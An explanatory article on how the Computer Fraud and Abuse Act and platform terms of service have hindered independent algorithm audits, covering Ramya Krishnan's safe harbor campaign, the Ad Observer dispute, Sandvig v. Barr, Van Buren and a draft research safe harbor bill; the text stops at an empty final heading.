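# Ramya Krishnan on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and independent research on platforms

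## The anti-hacking law and the dispute with Facebook, 2018 to 2021

Ramya Krishnan is a senior staff attorney at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a nonprofit that Columbia University and the Knight Foundation set up to defend free speech and the press in the digital age. She joined as its first legal fellow after litigating constitutional and administrative cases for the Australian government. According to her Knight Institute staff profile, *Ramya Krishnan*, she has led its campaign for a legal safe harbor for platform research, a rule that would protect researchers from legal claims if they meet stated conditions.

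The campaign concerns journalists and academics who study social media companies from outside. Much of what they want to know, such as who sees a job ad, depends on automated systems that the companies keep closed. Researchers can still test such a system by varying its inputs and comparing its outputs, a method called an algorithm audit. But a website's terms of service, its contract with users, often forbid the tools an audit needs. Since 2018 Krishnan has argued that these contracts let companies block the people who investigate them. For much of that time, researchers who broke the contracts also risked prosecution under a federal criminal statute.

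### How breaking a website's rules could count as hacking

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Knight Institute's Facebook 'safe harbor' proposal showcases need for comprehensive CFAA reform*, traces the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 to the 1983 film *WarGames*. In the film, a teenager dials into a Pentagon computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it and asked his joint chiefs whether this could happen. Congress initially wanted to protect government computers, but over the years it widened the law to cover almost anything connected to the internet.

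Researchers worry about section 1030(a)(2)(C) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access ...". A computer is protected if people use it in interstate or foreign commerce, so a social network's servers qualify. The clause does not require damage or intent to defraud.

Liability then depends on whether the access was authorized. Under the statutory definition, a person exceeds authorized access by entering a computer with permission and using that access to get or change information that "the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The definition leaves open what determines entitlement, which could be a password or a sentence in a contract that the user may not have read.

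Suppose a site requires users to agree not to collect its pages automatically, and a researcher agrees but then runs a script that collects them. On the ordinary view, she has broken a contract, and the company can close her account or sue her for breach. On the broad reading of the CFAA, she has also committed a federal crime, because the private company's rules determine whether her access was authorized. By breaking them, she either lacked authorization or exceeded it, and each page her script fetched was information from a protected computer.

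Prosecutors had already used this broad reading of the CFAA to charge Lori Drew, who had set up a fake MySpace account and used it to bully a girl who then killed herself. They won a conviction, but a district judge later overturned it. The Reporters Committee describes another case, in which a security researcher used a program to collect thousands of iPad owners' email addresses that a flaw in AT&T's registration system had left open to the public. He spent more than a year in jail before an appeal ended the case. Both prosecutions failed in the end, which counts against the broad reading, but the second would do little to reassure a graduate student planning a project.

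A first offense under this provision carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. It rises to ten years if the offender has an earlier CFAA conviction. Companies can also sue under the CFAA for compensatory damages and an injunction, most obviously if they can show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Those losses can include the reasonable cost of responding to an offense. Courts narrowed this criminal and civil liability in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) and *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but researchers in 2018 could not rely on that happening.

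### What the forbidden tools are for

Scraping means automatically collecting information from a website. A research account exists only to test how a platform treats a certain kind of user. The Benton Institute's *First Amendment advocates urge change in Facebook platform rules* recounts Krishnan's 2018 explanation of how researchers use both. She said scraping lets them find statistical patterns in how information moves across Facebook, while accounts with different names and biographies let them see how the platform responds to different people. Facebook banned both, and its terms also required users to give accurate information about themselves and have only one account.

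Research accounts have a respectable offline precedent in housing discrimination investigations, which send actors to pose as prospective tenants. The Reporters Committee calls this the most effective way to expose violations. The test depends on the actors lying to landlords, for example by giving a false name.

In data donation, users choose to share what a platform shows them, often through a browser extension. Researchers can then study what real people see without creating accounts for fictitious ones. But because the users are volunteers, their feeds may not resemble those of other users.

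An early audit of Facebook's advertising shows how much outsiders can learn and where they get stuck without these tools. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) asked whether Facebook skews an ad's audience even when the advertiser aims it at everyone alike. The team, from Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the nonprofit Upturn, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads.

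An advertiser picks a target audience and a budget. Facebook then runs an auction for each ad slot. It considers the bids along with its own estimates of how users will respond to each ad and how relevant they will find it, so the highest bid does not always win. To isolate the auction's effect, the researchers ran job ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varied only the content and the link. If Facebook ignored content, the ads should have reached similar audiences.

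Facebook gave advertisers a breakdown by gender and location but not by race, so the team used location to infer race. They took public voter records from North Carolina, which list race, and built an audience whose white members lived in one set of media markets and whose Black members lived in another. Facebook's location figures then showed the racial split. The researchers ran each housing ad a second time with the regions swapped, to avoid mistaking local tastes in property for racial differences. About a tenth of deliveries fell outside the chosen markets and provided no information about race.

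The skew was large. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience more than 90% male and more than 70% white. Ads for janitor jobs reached an audience more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience more than 72% Black, while others reached one only 51% Black. Budget alone also affected who saw an ad. The cheapest runs of one ad reached an audience more than 55% male, and the most expensive runs reached one under 45% male.

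In one experiment, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square, and aimed the ads at all US users. Men still made up about 60% of the audience for the masculine pictures and about 45% for the feminine ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook was very likely classifying the images by machine and using the results to decide who saw the ads.

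These figures predate changes to Meta's ad system. Under a June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. The system adjusts bids while a housing ad runs to bring its audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The Justice Department later announced compliance targets, with court oversight through June 27, 2026. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reports that the system launched in 2023 and that Meta then extended it to employment and credit ads.

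Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the repair in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* by running 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system switched on for one ad in each pair. Their measure, variance, is roughly the share of an ad's views that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. If men and women each make up half of that audience and the ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. In all 18 tests for race, variance exceeded 10% without the system and fell below 10% with it. On average, ads run with the system reached about 10% fewer people, and the cost of reaching each person was about 12% higher.

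The voluntary extension looked much weaker. When the team declared a hair-product ad as housing, its audience was 43–44% Black. When they declared it as employment or credit, the audience was 55–60% Black, close to the 60–65% it had with no correction. This comparison rests on a single ad, run for three different audiences, so it shows a gap but not how large the gap is across the market. Skew is not unique to Meta. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examined a US state agency's Google campaign for small-business support from April to November 2024. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google consistently favored users it had labeled male.

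None of these audits used scraping or fictitious accounts. Ali and colleagues bought ads and read the reports available to any advertiser, which lends some support to a company's claim that researchers have other means of access. But this method covers only the ads that researchers buy themselves. The 2019 team stated that it could not tell how housing or employment ads in general were delivered. To find out, researchers would need to see other advertisers' ads as they appear on people's screens, which requires donated data, test accounts or automated collection. Two months after the paper came out, Aleksandra Korolova, who co-wrote it, made a similar point in a Knight Institute (2019) statement, saying that Facebook's own tools "significantly limit what can be studied".

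### The request to Facebook

By then the Institute had been pressing Facebook for ten months. On August 6, 2018, it sent the company a letter, co-signed by Krishnan, on behalf of five people whose work Facebook's terms obstructed: the reporters Kate Conger and Kashmir Hill, the documentary maker Cameron Hickey, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the technologist Aviv Ovadya. The letter included a blueprint for amending the terms to permit scraping and temporary research accounts, according to the Knight Institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020). The amendment would cover only journalism and research in the public interest, and projects would have to protect users' privacy and the integrity of the platform.

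Under the broad reading of the CFAA, breaching a platform's terms makes access unauthorized, so Facebook could remove both the breach of contract and the crime by permitting the research in its terms. The Knight Institute listed both risks when it announced the letter, and noted that Facebook itself, federal prosecutors and some courts had interpreted the CFAA to cover violations of terms. It also argued that punishing this kind of research under the CFAA would violate the First Amendment. The requested change would not help anyone studying another company, and the Institute later took the idea to Congress as draft legislation.

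The obvious objection was Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data through an outside researcher's app. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook's rules?* (2018) pointed out that the Institute wanted Facebook to allow the practices that had just caused its worst scandals, automated data harvesting and the fake accounts in which the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", specialized. Krishnan answered in the Knight Institute announcement that Facebook did need to protect privacy better but could do so without blocking public-interest work, which was "often crucial to alerting the public to privacy and security risks". She was right about the value of such work, but it is still hard to tell a careful academic from a careless one before the data leaves Facebook,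 so protecting users depended on the privacy conditions.

In response to the proposal, Facebook conceded that its terms "sometimes get in the way" of journalists and researchers, but said they could get the data they needed through other channels. It also cited its "strict limits" on third parties' use of personal information, according to the First Amendment Coalition. On June 12, 2019, while talks continued, the Institute published an open letter from more than 200 researchers in support of the safe harbor. The researchers wrote that Facebook's claim about other channels was "mainly not true."

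Facebook ultimately rejected the proposal. Besides the other channels, its reasons included a consent decree, a binding settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that imposed privacy obligations on the company. Alex Abdo, the Institute's litigation director, later said in a Knight Institute statement that Facebook had argued "from the outset" that the decree required it to shut down even careful research.

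### Ad Observer

The disagreement soon came to involve a real project, the Ad Observatory, which New York University's engineering school launched in September 2020 to study political advertising on Facebook. Doctoral student Laura Edelson and computer science professor Damon McCoy ran it. Facebook already published a library of ads and the names of those behind them, but, as Techdirt (2020) explained, the library did not show how advertisers had targeted them. The researchers therefore turned to data donation, which involved no fictitious accounts. They built Ad Observer, a browser extension whose users agreed to send in limited, anonymous information about the political ads that Facebook showed them. More than 6,500 people had volunteered by late October.

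On October 16, 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter. It told them to stop using the extension and delete the data they had collected, and threatened further action if they did not comply by November 30. Facebook wrote that scraping tools, "no matter how well-intentioned, are not a permissible means of ..." (The Verge, quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). Edelson publicly refused, writing in a post, "The public has a right to know how political ads are targeted" (*Facebook seeks to block political ad targeting research*, Jamaica Observer, 2020).

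The Knight Institute represented Edelson and McCoy, and Krishnan commented on the case in its statement of October 23. She said that people who study Facebook should not have to make do with "the tools and data that Facebook deigns to make available", because Facebook chooses them to suit its own interests rather than the public's. This was her reply to the argument about other channels, such as the ad library, which lacked the targeting information the researchers wanted.

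Months of negotiation followed. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and a lead engineer on the project, which cut off the team's access to the ad library and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking how posts spread. In the Knight Institute statement the next day, Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project had also lost that access. The shutdown came hours after she had told Facebook that the team was studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks bad for Facebook, but the company had made its demand ten months earlier, and the timing alone cannot establish its motive.

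Facebook cited privacy, saying that the extension scraped information about users who had never agreed to take part and that Facebook's consent decree obliged it to act. A volunteer cannot consent for other people who appear on her screen. McCoy answered that these "users" were advertisers who had already agreed to make their ads public. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had tested the extension extensively before recommending it and disputed that it raised privacy concerns.

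Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the FTC, defended Facebook more carefully. He argued that even a well-designed outside tool can leak data, and that the decree made any leak far more costly for the company. In *Facebook, NYU, and the "risks" of public interest research* (2021), the political communication scholar Rebekah Tromble agreed with him about the risk but denied that it explained Facebook's choice. She argued that every outside use of Facebook data carried the same risk, including the access that businesses could get and academics could not, and that Ad Observer was among the safest. Facebook could have required regular audits and security tests of the extension, she wrote, and could have asked the FTC what the decree required.

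On August 5, two days after the shutdown, Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote unprompted to Mark Zuckerberg that the decree did not bar Facebook from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest". He also rebuked the company for publicly citing the decree to justify the shutdown. The letter refuted the claim that Facebook had no choice. It did not refute Chilson's narrower argument, since a company may be free to take a risk and still have reason not to, but from then on Facebook had to defend the shutdown as its own decision.

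The CFAA is surprisingly absent from this dispute. Facebook based its October letter on terms of service that prohibit bulk data collection, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020), and the Institute mentions no CFAA claim or threat against Edelson and McCoy in its statements on the case. Krishnan told an online panel in January 2022 that companies like Facebook "use their terms of service as a cudgel against public interest ...", as the Knight Institute reported, and that description fits the facts better than talk of hacking would. Facebook did not need a prosecutor or a judge to disable an account, so the Supreme Court's narrowing of the CFAA in *Van Buren* two months before the shutdown did not prevent it.

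## Sandvig v. Barr and Van Buren v. United States

*Van Buren* was the second of two rulings against a broad reading of the CFAA. The first, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), came out of a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed in June 2016, two years before the Knight Institute wrote to Facebook. The ACLU's clients were four academics and First Look Media Works, the publisher of *The Intercept*. They argued that the CFAA violated the First Amendment if it made their research a crime. Krishnan has no documented part in the case, and the lawyers listed for the researchers in the ruling all worked for the ACLU.

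### The audit of hiring sites

By 2020 the only remaining claim was a free speech claim by Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University. They wanted to know whether the algorithms on hiring sites rank job seekers differently by race, gender or age. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described their plan in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, the 2018 ruling in which he dismissed the other claims.

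The researchers would first use bots to visit the profiles of randomly chosen job seekers and get a demographic baseline. Then they would pose as employers, search for candidates and record the order in which the site ranked them. This could reveal a gap between groups but not explain it, because real candidates also differ in experience and other ways. So the researchers would also invent job seekers who varied by race, gender or age, have them apply for invented jobs, and compare their rankings. If invented candidates from one group consistently ranked lower with everything else held equal, the algorithm was probably responding to the trait itself or to something correlated with it.

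To avoid wasting real people's time, the researchers would give the fake jobs titles such as "This is not a real job, do not apply" and put a similar notice on the fake profiles. They would pay any fees the sites charged and delete the accounts and jobs when they finished. They expected almost no effect on the sites' operations. But every hiring site they planned to examine banned fictitious profiles, and most also banned crawling, so they could not do the study without breaking the rules.

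### Suing before anyone brought charges

Nobody had charged Mislove or Wilson with a crime. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered or face a real injury, but people who fear prosecution for their speech can qualify without breaking the law first. They must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the statute arguably forbids, and they must face a credible threat of prosecution.

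In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the government argued that the researchers had no real plans because both had testified that they had no "concrete" ones. Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted Wilson's explanation that he meant he did not yet have software, a timetable or assigned students. Wilson already had funding and approval from a research ethics board.

The government also denied that there was a credible threat of prosecution, citing guidance in which the attorney general cautioned against prosecuting people for violating terms of service. But the Justice Department had never ruled out such prosecutions and had brought two similar cases. The head of its computer crime section testified that he did not expect a prosecution on such facts, but that one was not "impossible", even if the harm was trivial. Bates concluded that this was not enough to remove the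 threat.

Bates found ripeness a closer question. A dispute is ripe when it is concrete enough for a court to decide. The government argued that nobody could know what the sites' terms would say when the research began. The researchers answered that terms can always change, so on the government's view they could challenge the law only after risking prosecution. He sided with the researchers because they had named four sites (LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo) and specified which rules they would break. He conceded that the court was poorly placed to predict the security risks of allowing such research, which would have mattered if he had reached the constitutional question.

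### Why the plan was not a crime

For much of the case, the researchers assumed that their plan violated the CFAA and sought a ruling that the First Amendment protected it anyway. After a hearing in November 2019, Bates asked both sides for more briefing on the statute. On March 27, 2020, he decided the case on statutory grounds, holding that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA.

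Bates divided the internet into public pages, which anyone may visit, and private areas, which require permission. Entering a private area without permission is the digital equivalent of trespass. The government argued that a homepage notice was enough to make an area private, even if the notice conditioned further access on a single term of service. Bates required an authentication gate, such as a password prompt, that checks whether the visitor has a right to enter. Mislove and Wilson would log in with their own test accounts' credentials, so they would not bypass a gate.

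Bates reasoned that terms of service are long, changeable and seldom read, so they give people poor warning of what could send them to prison. Enforcing them through criminal law would also risk letting every site owner decide what counts as a crime on their site. Finally, he found the statute ambiguous, and courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor and prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem. He applied this reasoning both to access without authorization and to the phrase "exceeds authorized access".

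The point about private legislatures is weaker than it seems because, as the law professor Eric Goldman noted in *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, authentication gates also let private companies set the boundaries of a crime. The point about warning is stronger, because a visitor who sees a password prompt knows that the owner is keeping some people out.

Bates found no crime, so he dismissed the case as moot and never decided whether the First Amendment protects researchers who give websites false information. He also left open whether a cease-and-desist letter could withdraw someone's permission to visit even public pages, and whether researchers could use false or borrowed business credentials to enter a restricted area. Wilson had once used a real business's information on the job site CareerBuilder, but both researchers promised not to do so in the planned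 study.

The ruling did not bind other courts, and companies could still sue for breach of contract or for interference with their servers. Goldman wrote that he "wouldn't volunteer to work on this research team" without the sites' cooperation.

### The officer and the license plate

The Supreme Court considered the same statute in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a law enforcement database. According to Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, a notorious local man asked him to look up a license plate to find out whether its owner was an undercover officer. The plate was fictitious, and the man was secretly working with the police. Van Buren ran the search for $5,000, knowing that department policy allowed searches only for police work. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime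 law* reports that a jury convicted him of a felony under the CFAA and that he received an 18-month sentence.

Researchers had a stake in his appeal because the case against him rested on the same broad reading of the CFAA. On July 7, 2020, the ACLU filed an amicus brief, a written argument from non-parties, for the *Sandvig* plaintiffs, the nonprofit Upturn, the Knight Institute and the ACLU's Washington affiliate. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2020) lists four lawyers, all from the ACLU. Krishnan is not among them, and any part she had in the brief is undocumented.

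The ACLU began by describing what researchers stood to lose. Federal agencies have long accepted undercover tests for housing and job discrimination, but many equivalent tests online require breaking a website's terms of service. LinkedIn, for instance, allowed each user only one account, under their real name, and other sites banned scraping, sharing logins or trying to work out how their systems operated. Upturn had recently lost the chance to study hiring technology with a major university because of concerns about terms of service.

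The ACLU argued that Congress had aimed the phrase "exceeds authorized access" at inside hackers, people who have some legitimate access but break into areas beyond it, perhaps with a stolen password. If the text was ambiguous, the ACLU said, the Court should choose the reading that avoided constitutional problems. Many sites forbid users to give any false information, and the ACLU argued that the government cannot make harmless lies a crime.

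### Gates up or gates down

On June 3, 2021, the Court ruled 6–3 for Van Buren. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion depended on the word "so" in the statute's definition, which covers information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" to mean in that particular manner or circumstance, which would make the limits in any policy or contract relevant. Barrett read it as referring back to the one method already mentioned in the definition, using a computer that the person has permission to access. Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that the word still mattered on her reading, because an employee might be free to read a paper file down the hall but not to open it on the computer.

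The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) recounts the Court's example that someone with access to Folder Y does not violate the CFAA by opening it for a forbidden reason, but someone who gets into the prohibited Folder X may. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. Van Buren could access the license-plate records, so his motive did not matter.

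Barrett also thought the government's reading implausible because it would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Her examples included reading the news on a work computer and using a pseudonym on Facebook.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, dissented. He argued that being entitled to do something means having a right to do it, and that rights over other people's property usually depend on the circumstances. A valet may drive a customer's car to park it, but may not take it for a joyride. This is persuasive as a point about ordinary English, since few people would say that Van Buren was entitled to sell a search.

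The government's reading fits the rest of the statute less well. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the majority answered that in computing "access" means entering a system or part of one, and that the CFAA defines damage and loss in terms of technological harm. The government also could not explain why Congress would forbid obtaining information for an improper purpose but not entering the computer for one.

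Thomas added that federal law already punishes many trivial acts, such as letting a horse graze on federal land. Orin Kerr, a computer crime scholar whose work Barrett cited five times, told the ABA Journal that the comparison fails because most people use hundreds of computers a day. On Thomas's reading, they might commit dozens of crimes daily.

A drawback of the majority's reading is that it leaves some insider misuse of data outside the CFAA. At oral argument, Alito had asked about a bank's fraud investigator who misuses customer records. If she is allowed to open them, she no longer violates the CFAA by taking them for a bad purpose, although other laws, such as those on wire fraud or trade secrets, may cover what she does with them.

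### Footnote 8 and Krishnan's reading

In footnote 8 of Van Buren, the Court declined to decide whether only technological barriers count as gates or whether courts should also consider "limits contained in contracts or policies".

The Congressional Research Service outlined several ways to understand this. A written rule might close a gate if it put an area off limits altogether, for example by forbidding employees to open the games folder. Or the test might be mainly technological, and written rules would help show what a barrier means. For example, a password may not exclude people if the company shares it and invites them to use it. The footnote might also leave room for earlier decisions in which a cease-and-desist letter ended a user's permission.

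If a written ban were enough, companies could recover much of what they had lost by redrafting their terms. Ohm predicts that courts will rarely allow this, because a gate should be visible, unlike a clause buried in legal text. In *Focusing the CFAA in Van Buren*, Kerr argues that the opinion supports an authentication test, which Bates had also adopted in *Sandvig*.

Alex Abdo, not Krishnan, responded for the Knight First Amendment Institute on the day of the ruling. He called the decision "important and welcome" but said that Congress should amend the CFAA to remove the remaining uncertainty and create a safe harbor. The ACLU went further in its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing*, saying the decision "makes clear" that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability. Footnote 8 of the decision supports Abdo's more cautious reading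 over the ACLU's.

In January 2022, Krishnan, Abdo and three others published *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, a Knight First Amendment Institute white paper. They concluded that *Van Buren* "strongly suggests" that researchers may automatically collect information they can lawfully access, even if a platform's terms forbid it, but noted that the Court had "explicitly declined to say this".

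They worried most that platforms could rewrite their rules. A ban on automated collection restricts what visitors do on a site. A platform could instead deny access to anyone who uses automated collection, and Krishnan and her co-authors thought it unclear whether that would count as a gate. EFF was more confident that such redrafting would fail, noting that the majority had rejected the government's attempt to present a rule about the purpose of a database search as a limit on access.

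### Four things a researcher might do

Scraping pages that anyone can open without an account looks safest under this test, because there is no gate. Terms of service that ban scripts restrict how someone reads the page, not whether she may see it. But Van Buren had a login, and the Court was interpreting "exceeds authorized access", so it did not decide whether visiting an open page can ever be "without authorization". The Ninth Circuit appeals court had doubted this in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2019), a dispute over scraping LinkedIn profiles. After *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court sent that case back for reconsideration.

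Technical obstacles complicate even this case. Rate limits cap how often a visitor can load pages, and CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to stop automated scripts. Both control the method of access without excluding any particular person. Krishnan and her co-authors asked whether getting around them would violate the CFAA, but the Court did not answer. Under an authentication test, it usually should not, since neither obstacle checks whether a visitor has a right to the information.

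A researcher who scrapes while logged in is closer to Van Buren's position, because she too has valid credentials and breaks a rule about using them. Under the ruling, her purpose is irrelevant. As EFF put it, a user who can look at housing ads does not commit a hacking crime by collecting them for a study of bias. Ohm counts a ban on automation, which restricts method rather than purpose, among the circumstance-based limits that the Court rejected. She could still violate the CFAA by entering a part of the site that is closed to her, for instance by breaking into another user's private messages. The company can also still sue her for breach of contract.

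Barrett's remark about Facebook pseudonyms is encouraging for researchers who use fictitious names, but it was an illustration and not part of the holding. *Sandvig* is more direct, since Bates found that test accounts with false information did not violate the CFAA. A password prompt confirms that a visitor controls an account without checking whether the account's owner exists. If a platform lets anyone join, a researcher gains no extra access by using a false name. Krishnan and her co-authors still considered the question open, even for a researcher who sees only what every account holder can see. The risk is greater on a site that admits only licensed businesses, because a false license would get the researcher past a check designed to exclude her.

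Continuing to access a platform after it revokes permission is the most dangerous of the four. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing access after a cease-and-desist letter did. *Van Buren* did not settle whether such a letter closes a gate. Goldman had called it "bizarre" that a letter might have more legal force than a contract. Ohm, by contrast, argues that if the law gives force to passwords, it should give the same force to a clear instruction to stay out.

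Ohm has the better argument about warning, since a researcher who has read such a letter cannot say the rule was hidden in the fine print. But a company would still decide, for any reason, whose visits became a crime. That matters especially for audits, because platforms have the most reason to send letters to people whose findings could embarrass them. Facebook had sent one to Edelson and McCoy less than eight months before the ruling.

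## The proposed legal safe harbor for platform research

Even if courts stopped treating violations of a website's rules as hacking, a platform could still sue a researcher for breach of contract. Krishnan wanted Congress to remove both risks. She explained how in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, a white paper that the Knight First Amendment Institute published with a draft bill on January 19, 2022. She wrote it with Alex Abdo, Stephanie Krent and Evan Welber Falcón of the Institute and the University of Arizona law professor Andrew Keane Woods. In 2018 the Institute had asked Facebook to change its terms, but the bill would not need any company's agreement.

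### Why platforms' own data is not enough

Facebook usually answered that researchers could work with the data it released. Krishnan and her co-authors objected that such data is limited, incomplete and late, that the company can withdraw it at any time, and that outsiders cannot verify it. Their examples include Social Science One, a partnership meant to give vetted academics data that Facebook had not shared before. The first data took almost two years to arrive, and several funders pulled out. Facebook then released far less than it had promised, and in 2021 it acknowledged major errors in the data, which several papers had already used.

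Verifying what platforms disclose would remain a problem even if Congress forced them to disclose more. Edelson and McCoy found that Facebook's supposedly comprehensive library of political ads was missing tens of thousands of them. Outsiders can find such a gap only if they have a record of the ads from a source other than Facebook.

Europe's experience with mandatory disclosure supports this. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to "publicly accessible data" but does not define the term. In *Why Independent Researchers Need Better Access to Platform Data* (Hendrix, 2025), LK Seiling, who coordinates a Berlin project on data access under the law, said platforms were defining the term themselves and mostly sharing totals such as likes and views.

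The warning about withdrawal has proved especially accurate. Facebook broke up the team that developed CrowdTangle after a run of bad press based on the tool's data. Meta closed the tool in August 2024, although it now offers some researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Access then cost at least $42,000 a month, according to *Enabling Independent Research Without Unleashing Ethics Disasters* (Lukito, Matias and Gilbert, 2023).

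Krishnan spoke about this at an online panel on the day the white paper came out. According to Glenn's *Institute Staff Attorney Warns of Legal Obstacles to Public Interest Research*, she said "We can't let these companies be the gatekeepers to information and research" about themselves. She also called on Congress to pass transparency legislation, so she saw the safe harbor as a supplement to mandatory disclosure.

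### Why a contract is enough to stop a study

Facebook's terms banned scraping, using research accounts, and helping others do either. They also purported to bind users who had closed their accounts. *Van Buren* gives no defense to a contract claim against a researcher who agreed to a rule and broke it.

Krishnan and her co-authors thought that courts might refuse to enforce such terms against research on public policy grounds. But few researchers can afford to test this in court, and a company can often stop a project with a letter. According to the white paper, some researchers and journalists had weakened their studies to comply with the terms, and others had abandoned important projects. The paper did not estimate how many had done so, and it is hard to count studies that never happened.

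### What the draft bill would protect

The draft bill would bar civil claims and criminal liability for collecting information from a platform as part of a research or newsgathering project that met certain conditions. The protection would cover claims for breach of contract and liability under the CFAA and similar state laws.

Researchers could collect publicly available information, even if people must log in to see it. They could also collect ads, the names of the advertisers and whatever the platform tells users about how it targeted the ads. The FTC could add other categories that would not unduly burden users' privacy. The permitted methods would include automated collection, data donation and research accounts.

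To qualify for the safe harbor, a project would have to aim to inform the general public about matters of public concern. Researchers could not use the data for anything else, so a company could not publish a study and then sell the dataset to marketers. Researchers would have to protect the data from theft and accidental disclosure. They could not publish anything that readily identified a user without that user's consent, unless the person was a public official or public figure. They also could not give the data to a government entity or use it to help one for any purpose, including surveillance.

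Anyone using research accounts would have to take reasonable measures to avoid misleading the platform's users. The draft contains no such duty toward the platform, which makes sense because a test account works only if the platform treats it as a real one. Finally, the project would have to avoid materially burdening the platform's technical operation.

The draft leaves much of the detail to the FTC, which would have 180 days to issue rules. The rules would have to specify the permitted methods and information, the required privacy measures, how to avoid misleading users, and what counts as a material burden. Krishnan and her co-authors reasoned that platforms differ and keep changing, and that an agency can update definitions more easily than Congress. Platforms with more than 100 million monthly users would report each year on whether the rules on privacy and misleading users were working.

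Anyone could use the safe harbor, because it would protect projects regardless of who runs them. Amateurs do some of the useful work, and "journalist" is hard to define. A narrow definition might also violate the First Amendment, and a platform or agency that decided who qualified could exclude its critics. Lukito and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of researchers, journalists and civil society workers, similarly worried that relying only on university ethics boards would shut out journalists and civil society groups, which do not have the same system.

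A researcher would judge for herself whether her project met the safe harbor's conditions, without advance approval from anyone. If a platform sued, she would have to prove to a court that the project met them.

Platforms could also keep their technical barriers and build new ones, since they still need to block commercial data collectors. A researcher who got past a barrier would remain protected if her project met the conditions. Krishnan and her co-authors expected that many researchers could get past the barriers because they collect data on a smaller scale than commercial or malicious operators do.

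The bill would stop a platform from suing a researcher but not from closing her account. Facebook cut off the Ad Observer team in 2021 by disabling accounts, and the bill would not have prevented that.

### Putting a hiring audit through the conditions

The audit that Mislove and Wilson planned in *Sandvig* would meet most of the conditions. The draft allows the automated collection and fictitious accounts it relied on. The notices on the fake jobs and profiles look like reasonable measures to avoid misleading real job seekers, and the small load on the sites is unlikely to count as a material burden. The researchers would have to store the collected profiles securely and keep real candidates' names out of anything they published.

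The candidate rankings are harder to classify because only employers see them, sometimes after paying. Under the draft, information can be public even if people must log in to see it, but the text does not mention accounts meant for one kind of customer. The FTC would have to decide whether information available only through those accounts is public.

A more serious problem would arise if the audit found discrimination. Read literally, the draft would not let the researchers give their data to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, because the ban covers every government entity. The agency could read any findings they published but would not have the underlying records. The rule protects users from surveillance but makes the audit less useful for enforcing the law.

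It is also unclear whether a hiring site would count as a platform under the draft, which defines one as a digital service that "facilitates public interactions between two or more users". LinkedIn fits easily, since its members post and comment in public. A job board is a weaker fit, because employers advertise openly but candidates apply in private.

The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022), or PATA, which adopted most of the Institute's draft, defines platforms more strictly. A platform must exist primarily for users to interact with each other's content and for the company to show them ads. It must also have at least 50 million monthly users in the United States for most of the year. There is a good case that LinkedIn meets this definition, but a specialist recruiting service such as Entelo, another site the researchers named, almost certainly does not.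 PATA therefore might not protect audits of some systems that determine which job candidates employers see.

### Privacy, bad faith and uncertainty

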